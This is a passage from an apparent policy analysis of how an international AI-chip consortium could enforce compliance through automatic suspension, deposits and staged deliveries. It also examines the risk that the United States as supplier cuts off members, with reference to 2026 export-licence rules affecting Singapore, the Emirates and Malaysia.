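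Under *automatic suspension*, a member loses access when a defined event occurs, and the members have to agree to restore it rather than to cut it off. In the earlier example, nine judges each have a 70 percent chance of wanting to punish a guilty member. A vote that needed six of them to impose a suspension would fail 27 percent of the time, but if six votes were needed to lift an automatic one, they would lift it less than 3 percent of the time. The strong version of jurisdictional certification comes closest to automatic suspension because its trade bars are already part of national law. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran worked in a similar way, though Russia and China refused to accept the result.

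An automatic rule needs a trigger that nobody can argue about for long. Refusing an inspection would qualify, as would failing to account for more than 1 percent of registered chips. "Insufficient effort" is too vague, because members would have to debate its meaning and would end up voting again. Even a clear trigger will sometimes catch a government that did its best and had bad luck. A quick appeal to a panel without members from the accused country, its allies or its rivals would reduce that risk.

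*Deposits* give a member something to lose even when it could replace its access. If it forfeits a deposit *D* after a finding against it, the test becomes

c < p × q × (r × V + D)

In the example with an outside supplier, where *V* is 6, the member complies once *D* exceeds 1.4. Deposits of this kind are part of one proposal for the United States to trade model access for commitments by other countries. Poor countries, however, cannot lock up much money. A fund that pays dividends could build up a deposit without asking for cash by holding back part of each member's share for several years and releasing it later with interest.

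Releasing benefits in stages raises *r*. A member that receives all its chips in the first year has little left to lose, but one that receives a tenth each year can still lose nine-tenths if the others catch it after the first delivery. With *r* at 0.9, the expected loss in the outside-supplier example would be 1.08, and the member would again comply. The proposal that suggests deposits also recommends steps that each side can reverse.

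Delivering benefits in stages gives members less reason to comply near the end, because a member that has received its last delivery has nothing left to wait for. Renewable agreements would help, as long as each new stage offered something worth having. But they would also make planning harder for a country that must decide whether to build a power plant for chips it may never receive.

All four devices work better on a trading hub than on a great power. None would stop a government that expected decisive military gains from cheating, because those gains (*c*) would far exceed anything a consortium could withhold. The devices also don't raise the chance of detection (*p*), so a consortium would still need random chip audits and shared customs records.

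### When the supplier breaks the bargain

The test so far assumes that a member which complies keeps its access. If it has a chance *u* of losing access anyway, shirking puts less at risk, and the test becomes

c < p × q × r × (1 − u) × V

With the original numbers, a 20 percent chance of an undeserved cut-off reduces the expected loss from 1.2 to 0.96, so the member stops complying. The break-even probability of such a cut-off is one in six. A member facing this risk is also likely to look for an outside supplier as insurance, which lowers *V* further.

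Partners of the United States have reasons to think that *u* is not zero, one being the June 2026 order against Anthropic's foreign users. Wasil cites the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal as evidence that a major power can leave an agreement when its politics change. Consortium rules can punish a small member that leaves, but few of the schemes let the other members penalize the main supplier. The kill switches in Intelsat for AGI are an exception, though they are too drastic for most disputes.

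The November 2026 crackdown raised the same doubt. On 15 November, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Business Today, it commits signatories to strengthen safeguards against illicit transfers of sensitive AI technology. The next day, Washington released a rule under which Singapore and the Emirates would need licences for advanced chips, with exceptions for certain American-linked companies in Singapore and pre-approved buyers in the Emirates. Israeli chip designers could not qualify for the "authorized" status open to firms from many other allied countries, according to Holland & Knight.

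Washington can defend the rule on the grounds that a licence requirement is not a ban and that it was responding to evidence of large diversions through the region. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it judged the risk of diversion there unacceptable. This test judges countries by results, which are easier to measure than a government's intentions. But it encourages better enforcement only if a country knows what result would lift the requirement and can trust the supplier to lift it.

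A consortium's treaty could promise continued access to members that meet their duties. It could publish the standard for judging them and require the supplier to compensate any member it cuts off without a finding against that member. The compensation could come from a deposit made by the supplier. Each emergency exception would make the promise less valuable to the partners who have to earn it.

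Malaysia had adopted export controls at Washington's request, and its officers seized the 30 servers in Kuala Lumpur on 15 October. Five weeks later the country needed American licences for advanced chips. A Malaysian customs chief who then asked for more inspectors would have had trouble showing how the country had benefited from the work of the existing ones.
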